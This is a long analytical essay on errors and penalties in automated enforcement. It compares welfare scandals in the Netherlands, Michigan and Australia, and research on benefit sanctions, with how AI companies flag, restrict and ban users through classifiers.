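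In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the Tax Authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the agency €2.75 million. That December a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which found that officials, lawmakers and judges had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the following month. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analyzed all childcare allowance applications from 2014 and 2018. *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (NL Times, 2022) reports that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to be selected for checks.

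The algorithm was only one of the ways officials chose whom to investigate, and Braun and colleagues note that the extent of its role remains unclear. The recovery rule caused much of the harm. If the authority had asked the family in the example above for €200, a wrong flag would have been an annoyance. Similarly, in AI services, a poor score that sends a few questions to a weaker model does far less harm than one that closes the account.

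The number of victims is uncertain. The most common estimate is that the authority falsely accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years. By the end of 2025, the government had assessed all of the more than 69,000 people who had applied for compensation, according to a letter on Officiële bekendmakingen, the state's publication site. About 44,000 received money, usually €30,000 or more. Officials gave each application a quick test and then a full assessment. Government figures given to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026) show that 14,805 parents failed the quick test but were recognized as victims in the full assessment. Another 92 were recognized only after they objected.

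The opposite error, compensating parents who were not victims, may have been just as large. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarizes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said that at least 20,000 of those compensated were not victims. The government had counted parents as victims if the authority stopped their allowance without first sending a letter. Many had received a letter, but officials assumed the letter records were incomplete and did not use them. The finance ministry replied that it could not say how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file. If NRC's sources are right, at most 24,000 of those paid were real victims.

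Parents whose losses exceeded the standard payment can claim more. The government wants to make all of them an offer by the end of 2027. Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported in September that the foundation handling most claims completes about 300 a month and would need to complete at least 675. The cost may still grow. On November 25, 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, a ruling that van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) raised in their parliamentary questions, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

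### Why one cut-off produces unequal errors

Removing nationality from a model does not guarantee equal treatment, even if the data are sound and the cut-off is the same for everybody. Suppose a city scores two groups of 1,000 people as high or low and flags everyone who scores high. In both groups, 50% of high scorers and 10% of low scorers have broken a rule, so the score is equally reliable. The groups differ only in how many people score high.

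| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a high score (flagged) | 400 | 100 |
| Flagged people who broke a rule | 200 | 50 |
| Flagged people who are innocent | 200 | 50 |
| All innocent people in the group | 740 | 860 |
| False discovery rate | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 27% | 6% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, since half of those flagged are innocent. But an innocent member of group A is more than four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of group B. The difference arises because 26% of group A and 14% of group B broke a rule. For any group,

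false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × share of rule-breakers caught

where p is the share of the group that broke a rule and FDR is the false discovery rate. If p differs between two groups and the false discovery rates are equal, the false positive rates can only match if the city catches a smaller share of the rule-breakers in the group with the higher p.

The city could, for instance, randomly ignore nearly four in five of group A's high scorers. Both false positive rates would then be about 6%, and both false discovery rates would still be 50%. But the city would catch only 17% of the rule-breakers in group A, compared with 36% in group B, and people in group B could fairly complain that the city was stricter with them. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that no imperfect score can equalize all three measures when groups break the rules at different rates.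 Designers therefore have to choose which kind of inequality to accept.

In this example, p is the true rate. In practice, a city knows only how often its investigators found fault, and past enforcement may have inflated that rate for some groups.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam knew about all these problems when it began developing Smart Check in 2019. The city wanted a model that would flag fewer welfare applications than its caseworkers did and be right more often. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model used a type of algorithm whose workings people can follow. It had only 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, and it excluded gender, nationality and age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

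The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it faced the same difficulty as Rotterdam. The label was "investigation worthy", which the city admitted was partly a matter of opinion. More than half the training cases had the label, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7%.

In 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants, and found that it was biased against migrants. Lighthouse Reports has published figures for the original model.

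| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of these measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The rates imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data had the "investigation worthy" label, compared with about 47% of the Dutch applicants. The data cannot show how much of that gap was real and how much reflected the caseworkers' judgment.

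Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it aimed to equalize the share of all applicants in each group that it wrongly flagged. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

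The team then reweighted the training data. Investigation-worthy cases counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one. Cases with nothing wrong got the opposite weights. This weakened the link in the data between non-Western nationality and being worth investigating. When the city repeated the test, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants had almost disappeared. But the gap in false discovery rates had grown, and so had the disadvantage of full-time parents, a group the city had not checked for bias.

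In 2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the earlier bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs.

The model probably flagged too many applications because half the cases in its training data were suspicious, which led it to overestimate how common such cases were. A higher cut-off could have fixed that. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. It may partly be chance, since splitting 1,600 applications by nationality and then by outcome leaves small groups. Whatever the cause, the correction worked on old applications but not on new ones a year or two later.

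The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the project manager wanted another year of testing but conceded that the city could not be certain the model didn't discriminate. But according to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the pilot did well on its chosen measures and ended because of the city council's concerns. The journalists' version is more convincing because it rests on figures the city itself calculated. Politics also mattered, though. A council of welfare recipients and advocates had opposed the project since 2022, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that scoring everyone was disproportionate.

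After ending the pilot, Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, who were also biased. The city had run the same test on them, which is unusual, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It had spent roughly €500,000 on the project, and it still needed to compare live results for different groups to discover that the model was unfair.

### What AI companies say about their signals

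Nobody outside the AI companies can run such a comparison on their customers, because the companies disclose much less than Amsterdam did. They do say that they draw conclusions from how people behave. In January 2026, OpenAI began using age prediction in ChatGPT to find users who are probably under 18 and give them a more restricted version. OpenAI said the model uses the account's age, the times of day the person is usually active, changes in their use over time, and their stated age. If the prediction is uncertain, the user gets the restricted version. An adult restricted by mistake can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, the verification firm that Anthropic also uses.

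Like the welfare models, OpenAI's age prediction system for ChatGPT relies on traits that merely correlate with what it is trying to estimate. An adult with a new account who mostly uses ChatGPT in the late afternoon may look like a teenager. OpenAI's announcement did not include error rates or describe the training data. Most people can easily correct a mistake by passing a face check, but some honest people fail it.

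Anthropic does not allow anyone under 18 to use Claude. It said in December 2025 that it flags users who mention being a minor and was developing a classifier for subtler signs in conversation. Its help page on identity checks lists underage use and creating an account from an unsupported location among the reasons for a ban, but Anthropic does not explain there how it detects either. Anthropic also says a request for ID may be part of "routine platform integrity checks", so someone who gets one can't tell whether the company suspects them or is asking everybody.

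OpenAI weighs "trust verification" among other factors for its cybersecurity program, and it may ask an organization for further "trust information". It does not publish how often it turns down legitimate applicants, how much each factor counts, or what would disqualify someone, so applicants who fail can only guess what to improve. It also does not say whether it calculates a score or staff simply form an impression.

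A company that wants to predict misuse will probably start from its record of banned accounts, and it will then have the same labeling problem as Rotterdam, because the bans show only whom its classifiers and staff caught. If the classifiers flag security researchers too often, a model trained on those bans will rate security researchers as dangerous. Rotterdam could see how skewed its data were because it had also investigated people at random. An AI company could review a random sample of accounts far more cheaply than a city can visit homes, but malicious users are so rare that a sample of a few thousand might not contain one.

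### When a score counts as a decision

Organizations often defend a score by saying that it is only advice and a person decides. *Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, reports that one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision. It concludes that there was no automated decision-making. The childcare allowance also had a human reviewer, but that person had little information besides the score.

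In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on whether producing a credit score can itself count as making a decision about a person. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells that score to lenders. After a lender refused someone credit because of a poor score, the person asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender made the decision.

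The court disagreed. EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The court held that producing the score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in choosing whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise nobody would be answerable, because the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score and the agency could say it had not made the decision. Organizations may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. If they rely on a contract or consent, the person can demand human review and contest the result.

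Under the SCHUFA ruling, the test is how heavily a decision relies on the score, so an employee's approval is not enough by itself. Amsterdam's three-step procedure would probably pass if staff sometimes disagreed with the model. An AI company whose reviewers nearly always followed an outside firm's fraud score would be in a weaker position, and the firm that calculated the score might also be responsible. It is less clear which AI restrictions have a "similarly significant" effect. Sending one question to a weaker model almost certainly doesn't, but closing the account of someone whose work depends on it might. The case was about credit and did not settle this.

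## Detecting rule-breaking and punishing the wrong people

### Why most flags can be wrong

A risk score predicts who might break a rule, while a detector is meant to establish who did. The earlier example of 10 malicious users among 100,000 showed that even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent people, and a larger example shows what would reduce this problem.

Suppose an AI service has 1,000,000 users, and 1,000 of them are trying to misuse it. Its detector flags 99% of the abusers and 1% of the innocent users, which comes to 990 abusers and 9,990 innocent people. About 91% of the flagged users are therefore innocent. The company could truthfully call this detector 99% accurate, and a manager who heard only that figure might close every flagged account.

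Catching the ten abusers it missed would hardly change the picture. Lowering the false positive rate would:

| False positive rate | Abusers flagged | Innocent users flagged | Share of flagged users who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 990 | 100 | 9% |

As a rule of thumb, most flags will be wrong unless the false positive rate is lower than the share of users who are abusers, which is 0.1% here. A second check helps only somewhat. If human reviewers cleared nine in ten of the innocent people on the original list and kept 95% of the abusers, about 1,000 innocent users and 940 abusers would remain. Even that result assumes that the reviewers don't repeat the detector's mistakes.

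Rule-breaking is much more common among benefit claimants than misuse probably is among AI users. Rotterdam found violations in about 21% of its random sample. At that rate, fewer than 4% of the people flagged by the same detector would be innocent. So the rarity of rule-breakers can't explain why Michigan and Australia punished so many people wrongly. Their systems used poor evidence or skipped a judgment that a person should have made. An AI company can make those mistakes too, and because misuse is probably rarer, a larger share of the people it flags would be innocent.

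### Many requests, many chances of error

Safety classifiers mostly check requests, and a busy user sends a lot of them. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent requests, and each request carries the same independent risk, the chance that an innocent user gets at least one flag in 1,000 requests is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of permitted requests and its errors are independent, a user who sends 100 permitted requests has about a 10% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. For 5,000 requests, the chance is over 99%. A programmer who lets a model work on code all day can reach these numbers quickly, so even this low error rate makes a false flag nearly certain for the heaviest users.

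Real flags cluster by user rather than occurring independently. Someone who uses a model to write wedding speeches may send 10,000 requests without a flag, while a malware analyst may trigger the classifier every hour, and again when rephrasing the question. In the most extreme case, one user in 1,000 has every request flagged and nobody else has any. The average is still 0.1%, but the flagged users can't use the service at all. The 63% figure is thus probably too high an estimate of the share of heavy users who get flagged, and the average doesn't show how much worse the classifier works for specialists.

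If a company closes accounts after a certain number of flags, the effect on innocent users depends on whether the classifier's errors are independent or clustered. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests and the errors are independent, about 8% of innocent users would collect at least three flags within 1,000 requests. If the errors cluster in security and biology, the innocent users who reach three flags would mostly be security researchers and biologists, so the count would partly reflect occupation.

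### Michigan's fraud computer

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a $52 million computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to accuse people of fraud and punish them. The agency was short of money after the 2008 financial crisis. Unemployment had peaked at 15.3%, and in 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to an explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reports that the state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that the system had automatically imposed large fines. People who sued the state said it had also seized their paychecks and tax refunds.

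Michigan's unemployment agency eventually reviewed 62,784 fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which the accused person had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results separately for cases the computer decided alone and cases it passed to an investigator.

| Who decided | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
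|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Altogether the agency reversed 43,928 findings, or 70%, according to the business association SBAM. The often-cited 93% error rate for MiDAS comes from an initial review.

The agency said most of these people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In other cases, an employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later discovered that the person had not earned them in the weeks they claimed benefits. The agency had an interest in describing its errors this way, since an overpayment sounds better than a false accusation. But if its description is right, MiDAS was often correct that the records didn't match, and the agency's mistake was to treat a mismatch as proof of dishonesty without asking the person about it.

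Investigators reduced the error rate but did not fix the problem. A person who starts with a computer's accusation and the same incomplete records can easily reach the same conclusion. The gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure exactly how much the investigators helped, because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

The agency said it would refund more than $20.8 million after the review. In October 2022 the State of Michigan (2022) also announced a $20 million settlement of the lawsuit, which claimants had filed in 2015. A judge gave final approval 15 months later. Many people could not share in the settlement because the state supreme court had ruled in 2019 that the class could include only those from whom the agency first took money on or after March 9, 2015.

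### How Robodebt averaged people into debt

Australia made a similar mistake with wages, on a larger scale, in its Robodebt scheme. To recover benefits overpaid since the 2010–11 tax year, the Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported while claiming with their tax records. Benefits depended on what someone earned in each fortnight, but the tax records showed annual income, so the department averaged the annual income across fortnights.

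A person might work for the first half of the tax year, earn A$26,000, lose the job, and claim benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no earnings while on benefits. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight they were unemployed. According to ANU Reporter, the scheme based its debts on the difference between averaged and reported income. This person would therefore owe money despite having reported their income correctly.

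Averaging is accurate for people with steady pay all year, but few of them claim unemployment benefits. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, pointed out in The Conversation that many recipients don't work standard full-time hours. Averaging works especially badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The method was therefore least reliable for the people most likely to need benefits. Errors could also be hard to prove, since a recipient might need payslips from five years earlier.

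Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The government collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, The New Daily (2023) reported. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it for almost three more years, according to a summary of the inquiry in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

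That inquiry, a royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted those words in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* when he received the report. Witnesses had said officials ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. Holmes also concluded that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm.

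The failure in Robodebt came earlier than in Michigan, in the evidence itself. An annual total cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so an official who accepted the averaged figure would have approved the same false debt. Human staff would have helped only if they had looked for better evidence.

According to a timeline in The Conversation, the government agreed in 2020 to repay A$751 million plus A$112 million in interest, and in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people will receive compensation.

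### Australia's automatic cancellations

While the royal commission was at work, another Australian computer system was unlawfully stopping people's benefits. It was part of the Targeted Compliance Framework, a set of rules introduced in 2018 to penalize job seekers who repeatedly fail to meet their obligations.

Most job seekers deal with a provider, an outside organization the government pays to help them find work. The provider can record a demerit when someone misses an appointment or a job-search target without a valid reason. After five demerits, Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, assesses whether the person can meet the requirements. If it decides they can, they enter the "Penalty Zone", where they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' payment for the second. After the third, the agency cancels the payment, and they have to wait four weeks and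 apply again.

Until April 2022, an official who found that someone had no reasonable excuse for a third failure was legally required to cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so that officials also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate in that person's circumstances. But the computer system still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded the failure, so no one could use the new discretion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the federal government, published *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), which found that these cancellations were unlawful. They affected 964 people before the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) paused them in July 2024.

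DEWR had drafted the amendment itself. It told the Ombudsman that it had not planned to alter any processes because the change was meant to reflect existing practice. Its policy staff thought the lawyers understood how the automated process worked, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the amendment implied. The department's quality checks didn't catch the error.

Here the detection may often have been correct, because an official had spoken to each person and found no reasonable excuse, but the decision about the penalty was wrong in many cases. When DEWR later reviewed the cases, it chose to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if someone had used the discretion properly. By December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964, so by its own test about two-thirds of the cancellations should not have happened. The 604 people repaid by then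 received an average of about A$1,450. These figures come from the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), which criticized DEWR for making people find old records to claim any further losses from the department's mistake.

The providers' reports were unreliable too. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 alleged failures by people in the Penalty Zone and rejected 27% of them after talking to the person. In about a fifth of the rejected cases, a medical condition had prevented the person from complying. In another fifth, the person was confused about the requirement and, for example, turned up on the wrong day or at the wrong place. In the third quarter of 2024, the agency found that 51% of the people it assessed could not do what their provider had asked. The most common reason for this finding was information the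 person had not disclosed before.

People whose payments were suspended had four weeks to get back in touch with employment services before losing their benefits altogether, but because of a separate fault, the computer system generally cancelled their payments too early. This went on from December 2020 to the end of 2025, according to DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework*. Deloitte, a consulting firm that DEWR had asked to examine the system, could not assure DEWR that the system's decisions were sound.

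Figures on the scale of the harm vary widely. The Ombudsman cited an analysis in The Guardian that counted more than 300,000 illegal cancellations. Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026) reports that the government has invited more than 50,000 people to claim compensation. These figures don't necessarily conflict, since DEWR is inviting only the people it considers most likely to be eligible, and anyone else affected can still apply.

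In December 2025 the government promised money for compensation and for human decision-makers, who are to consider factors such as homelessness and domestic violence before reducing or cancelling a payment. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, DEWR's secretary, Simon Duggan (2026), said that paused penalties would resume only once he was satisfied that the systems would operate lawfully. On October 26, 2026, DEWR restarted suspensions for refusing work and cancellations for failing to reconnect within four weeks, the type of cancellation the computer had been making too early. It expects to restart the remaining penalties in early 2027.

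*Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (The Point, 2026) reported that welfare groups had urged the government not to go ahead. The 2022 law also required the secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework, covering fairness and bias in automated employment services. More than four years later, this safeguard is still a draft, though DEWR consulted the public on it in September.

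### Fable 5's biology classifier

Michigan could ask an employer when someone had earned their wages. Anthropic has no comparable way to find out whether a question about a virus came from a medical student or from someone planning an attack, so it has to judge mostly from the words of the request.

Fable 5 launched with a broad classifier that diverted almost all biology questions to Opus 5, a model less capable in biology. Anthropic's tests had shown that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks and could give an attacker significant help that was unavailable elsewhere. The company considered a possible catastrophe worse than frustrating legitimate users with false positives.

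Harmful and beneficial biology can look the same. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. A skilled attacker can therefore describe a dangerous project as ordinary research, and a classifier that relied on such descriptions would be easy to fool.

Anthropic sorts biology requests into four groups: clearly benign, very likely benign, dual-use, and clearly harmful. It intends to block the last two. The "safety margin" is the part of the very likely benign group that the classifier also blocks as a precaution. No classifier can place every request exactly, so without the margin some dangerous requests that looked a little safer than they were would get through. At launch the margin was so wide that even questions about lab results or symptoms could trigger a fallback.

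In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the margin. It says it rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it on new examples, rather than just making it less sensitive, which is easier but lets more dangerous requests through. It says it then checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. Its announcement doesn't include figures for how many such requests either version missed, so outsiders can't judge how the change affected safety.

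Anthropic itself measured the 85% drop in biology fallbacks. If the old classifier diverted 100 questions, the new one would divert about 15. The drop alone isn't enough to work out how many of those 15 were harmless, or the false positive rate, which is the share of all harmless biology questions that were diverted.

Anthropic counts a blocked request as a false positive only if it falls outside the categories the classifier is supposed to block. After the update, Fable 5 still sent virology, toxicology and molecular design questions to Opus 5, and Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A vaccine researcher whose question is blocked is innocent, but Anthropic counts the block as correct. The classifier could therefore have a false positive rate of zero and still block every honest virologist. The Life Sciences Verification Program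 now gives such researchers another route, though they have to apply and prove who they are.

MiDAS also detected real problems, such as overpayments, that were poor evidence of intent. The important difference is that Michigan fined people as fraudsters, whereas Anthropic gives the researcher a weaker answer.

### What companies disclose about security classifiers

In their help pages for security professionals, Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge errors but don't give error rates. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may block security work even when an approved user's tier allows it, and says it is still reducing these false positives. OpenAI tells approved Daybreak users that its safeguards may block, slow or reroute requests that seem too ambiguous to complete safely, and asks them to contact support if a clearly defensive request is blocked.

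Anthropic's figure of over 99% for the classifier it added to Fable 5 after the June shutdown is a catch rate, like the 99% in the million-user example, where 91% of flagged users were innocent. To work out how many flags are wrong, outsiders would also need the false positive rate and some idea of how common misuse is, which is hard to estimate. A company could avoid this problem by having people review a random sample of flagged requests and publishing the share that turned out to be harmless. Michigan's review did roughly this for fraud findings, but it came several years too late.

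An average error rate over all users would not be enough, because errors cluster. In OpenAI's internal test, a general model completed 1.5% of the advanced requests, so someone whose daily work resembles those requests would be blocked almost every time, even if the average rate were low. A useful figure would be specific to a field, such as the share of malware-analysis requests from verified defenders that the classifier blocks.

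### A weaker answer or a closed account

The harm done by a given error rate depends on the penalty. Suppose an innocent user sends 1,000 requests to a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of them, again assuming independent errors. If each flagged request goes to a weaker model, the user gets one weaker answer on average. If the first flag closes the account permanently, the user loses an average of 368 of the 1,000 requests. That ban rule is deliberately extreme, but it shows why a company can tolerate a far higher error rate for fallbacks than for bans.

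The calculation also leaves out some of the harms of a ban. People whose accounts are closed can lose saved conversations and unfinished work, and a business that has built a product on the model may have to stop serving its own customers. A fallback gives most people a slightly worse answer to a single question, which they can rephrase or take to another service. But a toxicologist whose questions nearly all trigger the classifier effectively loses the better model.

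Losing special access falls between these two penalties. Anthropic, for example, can narrow or withdraw access to its cyber program at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A mistake here can stop a security tester's specialized work but leaves most other uses unaffected.

Errors that do little harm at first can lead to wrongly closed accounts later. People rarely complain about a single weaker answer, so a company that gives one in response to a flagged request may never learn that the flag was a mistake. If it later counts old flags when deciding whose account to close, it will be treating unexamined errors as evidence of misuse. Michigan did much the same when it took a mismatch in its records as proof of fraud. To avoid this, a company would have to examine the flagged requests themselves and give the user a chance to explain them before closing an account.

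## What penalties do to behaviour

A penalty needs to change behaviour as well as fall on the right people. It may change how the person who receives it behaves later. The threat of it may also lead other people to follow the rules, which is known as deterrence, or to leave the system or find a way around it. Governments often defend benefit sanctions as a deterrent, but Pattaro, Bailey and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Benefit Sanctions*, found that most of the 94 studies they reviewed measured what happened to people who had already lost money, because that is easier to observe than deterrence.

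Economists expect a sanction to push people into work by making unemployment worse, so that they search harder and settle for lower pay. By the same reasoning, some people will stop claiming without finding a job, because a reduced benefit is no longer worth the appointments and paperwork. Critics argue that people also need some money to look for work effectively.

### Sanctioned claimants in Britain

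In 2018 a parliamentary committee urged DWP to evaluate its sanctions. The department finished a draft in August 2020 and withheld it for more than two years. It published the draft in April 2023, after the Information Commissioner formally instructed it to, according to the University of Glasgow's *UK Parliament Committee Session on Effectiveness of Benefit Sanctions* (2023).

DWP's *The Impact of Benefit Sanctions on Employment Outcomes* (2023) followed about 600,000 Universal Credit claimants between January 2016 and August 2018 and estimated how a sanction changed the rate at which they left the benefit. It counted claimants as unsanctioned until the day of their sanction, so that their earlier time on the benefit was not mistaken for an effect of the penalty. It also adjusted for age, sex, health, past earnings and local jobcentre.

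After a sanction, people left Universal Credit at a rate 8% higher than they otherwise would have. The rate of leaving with employer-reported earnings fell by 24%, and the rate of leaving without them rose by 86%. (DWP's text describes these figures as changes in the length of claims, but its model measures rates of leaving.) Together, these results imply that if 100 unsanctioned claimants left in a given period, about 71 would have recorded pay and 29 would not. In a similar sanctioned group, about 108 would leave, about half of them with recorded pay. Those without recorded pay include self-employed people, because the data cover only wages that employers report. DWP does not know what happened to the rest.

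Many people on Universal Credit take a job and keep claiming because the pay is low. When DWP counted those moves as well, a sanction reduced the rate of entering work by only 3%. In a separate analysis of 1.27 million claimants, those who had been sanctioned earned on average £34 a month less in the six months after leaving the main job-seeking group, mostly because they earned less while employed. The loss was £15 for people who received only a first-level sanction, £79 for those who reached a second and £94 for those who reached a third. But people who are sanctioned repeatedly probably have other problems too, so longer penalties may not be the cause of the larger losses.

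The £34 figure depends heavily on the statistical adjustments. In the raw data, sanctioned claimants' average monthly earnings rose by £234, from £162 before the claim to £396 after it, while other claimants' rose by only £145, from £349 to £494. Adjusting is reasonable because people who start with very low earnings have more room to recover. But the adjustments can use only what DWP recorded, which doesn't include how motivated claimants were or how chaotic their lives had become.

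### What happened under stricter providers

The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, got around that problem by studying the Work Programme, a scheme that randomly assigned long-term claimants to one of several providers in their area. Some providers referred far more people for sanctions than others did, so two similar people could face very different chances of a sanction by luck. *Audit insights DWP* describes how the auditors used that difference to estimate the effect of a sanction. This method, called an instrumental-variable design, assumes that strict providers did not also differ in other ways that affected people's job prospects, such as the quality of their help.

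Sanctions made people on Jobseeker's Allowance, the older unemployment benefit, more likely to be employed in later months. Sanctioned claimants spent fewer days on benefits, and about half of that reduction was time in work, while the rest was time with neither work nor benefits. They earned more over the first six months, but the auditors found no significant difference over three or twelve months. But for people on Employment and Support Allowance, which is for those whose illness or disability limits their work, sanctions reduced employment and earnings and increased the time they spent claiming without working.

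The auditors called their results preliminary. They studied only people who had been without earnings for most of a year, at the sanction rates of early 2014, and their data omitted self-employment, which accounted for about 15% of the jobs that Work Programme participants found. Still, random assignment gives their result for job seekers more weight than DWP's estimate that sanctions slow the move into paid work. In both studies, a good part of the fall in benefit claims came from people who left benefits without a job.

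### Does the threat work better than the penalty?

In its *Benefit sanctions evaluation context note, 6 April 2023* (2023), published alongside the draft, DWP argued that the draft would mislead because it measured only the effect on people who were sanctioned. DWP said the possibility of a sanction also encourages everyone else to attend appointments, and thought this benefit was likely to balance the losses. It cited randomized trials in which closer supervision moved people into work, and a survey in which 72% of Universal Credit claimants agreed that the possibility of sanctions made them more likely to look for work.

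The trials tested how often claimants had to report to the jobcentre, so they can't separate the threat of losing money from the effect of seeing an adviser more often. The survey recorded what people thought they did. DWP had also tried to measure deterrence directly by comparing strict and lenient jobcentres, but left out the results because they changed so much with the details of the model. The draft argued that the harm mattered less because fewer than 3% of claimants were under sanction at a time. That share has since roughly doubled, although DWP has changed how it calculates the rate.

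The Swiss evidence is better because officials send a warning before they stop a benefit. A job seeker who seems to have broken a rule receives a letter giving the reason and has about two weeks to explain. If the authority rejects the explanation, it stops the whole benefit for a fixed number of days. *How Effective are Unemployment Benefit Sanctions?* (Arni, Lalive and van Ours, 2009) studied 23,961 unemployment spells that began in 1998 and 1999. About 20% of the job seekers received a warning, and about 8% lost money.

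The warning alone raised the rate at which people found jobs by 17%, and the cut raised it by a further 16%. The rate at which unemployed people left the labor market also rose, by 89% after a warning and by another 67% after a cut. That rate was low to begin with, and many of those who left later returned to work. The next spell of work tended to be shorter for people whose benefits had been cut, but the warning alone had no clear effect on its length.

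The researchers then calculated the net effect on sanctioned people's earnings. They left unemployment 33 days sooner, which gave them about a month of extra pay. But over the following two years they earned 6,170 francs less than they would have without the sanction, or about 63 days of pay. The net loss was about 30 days of pay.

To estimate deterrence, Arni and colleagues compared 52 employment offices that issued warnings at different rates. If the lenient offices had become as strict as an office well above the average, job seekers who were never sanctioned would have found work about ten days sooner, but in worse-paid jobs, and would have lost about four days' pay on balance. The link between strictness and finding a job was only weakly significant. However, *The Effect Of Benefit Sanctions On The Duration Of Unemployment* (Lalive, van Ours and Zweimüller, 2005), an earlier Swiss study,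 also found that closer monitoring shortened unemployment for people who were not sanctioned. DWP is probably right that the threat affects everyone, but the Swiss results suggest that it also pushes them toward lower pay.

The Swiss study also casts doubt on DWP's finding that sanctions delay paid work. It jointly modeled who gets sanctioned and who leaves unemployment, to account for hidden differences between people. DWP followed the same general approach but skipped this step, and admitted that its method fell short of the latest academic standard. When the Swiss researchers left the step out, warnings appeared to slow job finding by about 5% instead of speeding it up by 17%. DWP's finding could be an error of the same kind. Its finding that people leave without work is more reliable, because the same result appeared in the Swiss data with or without the correction.

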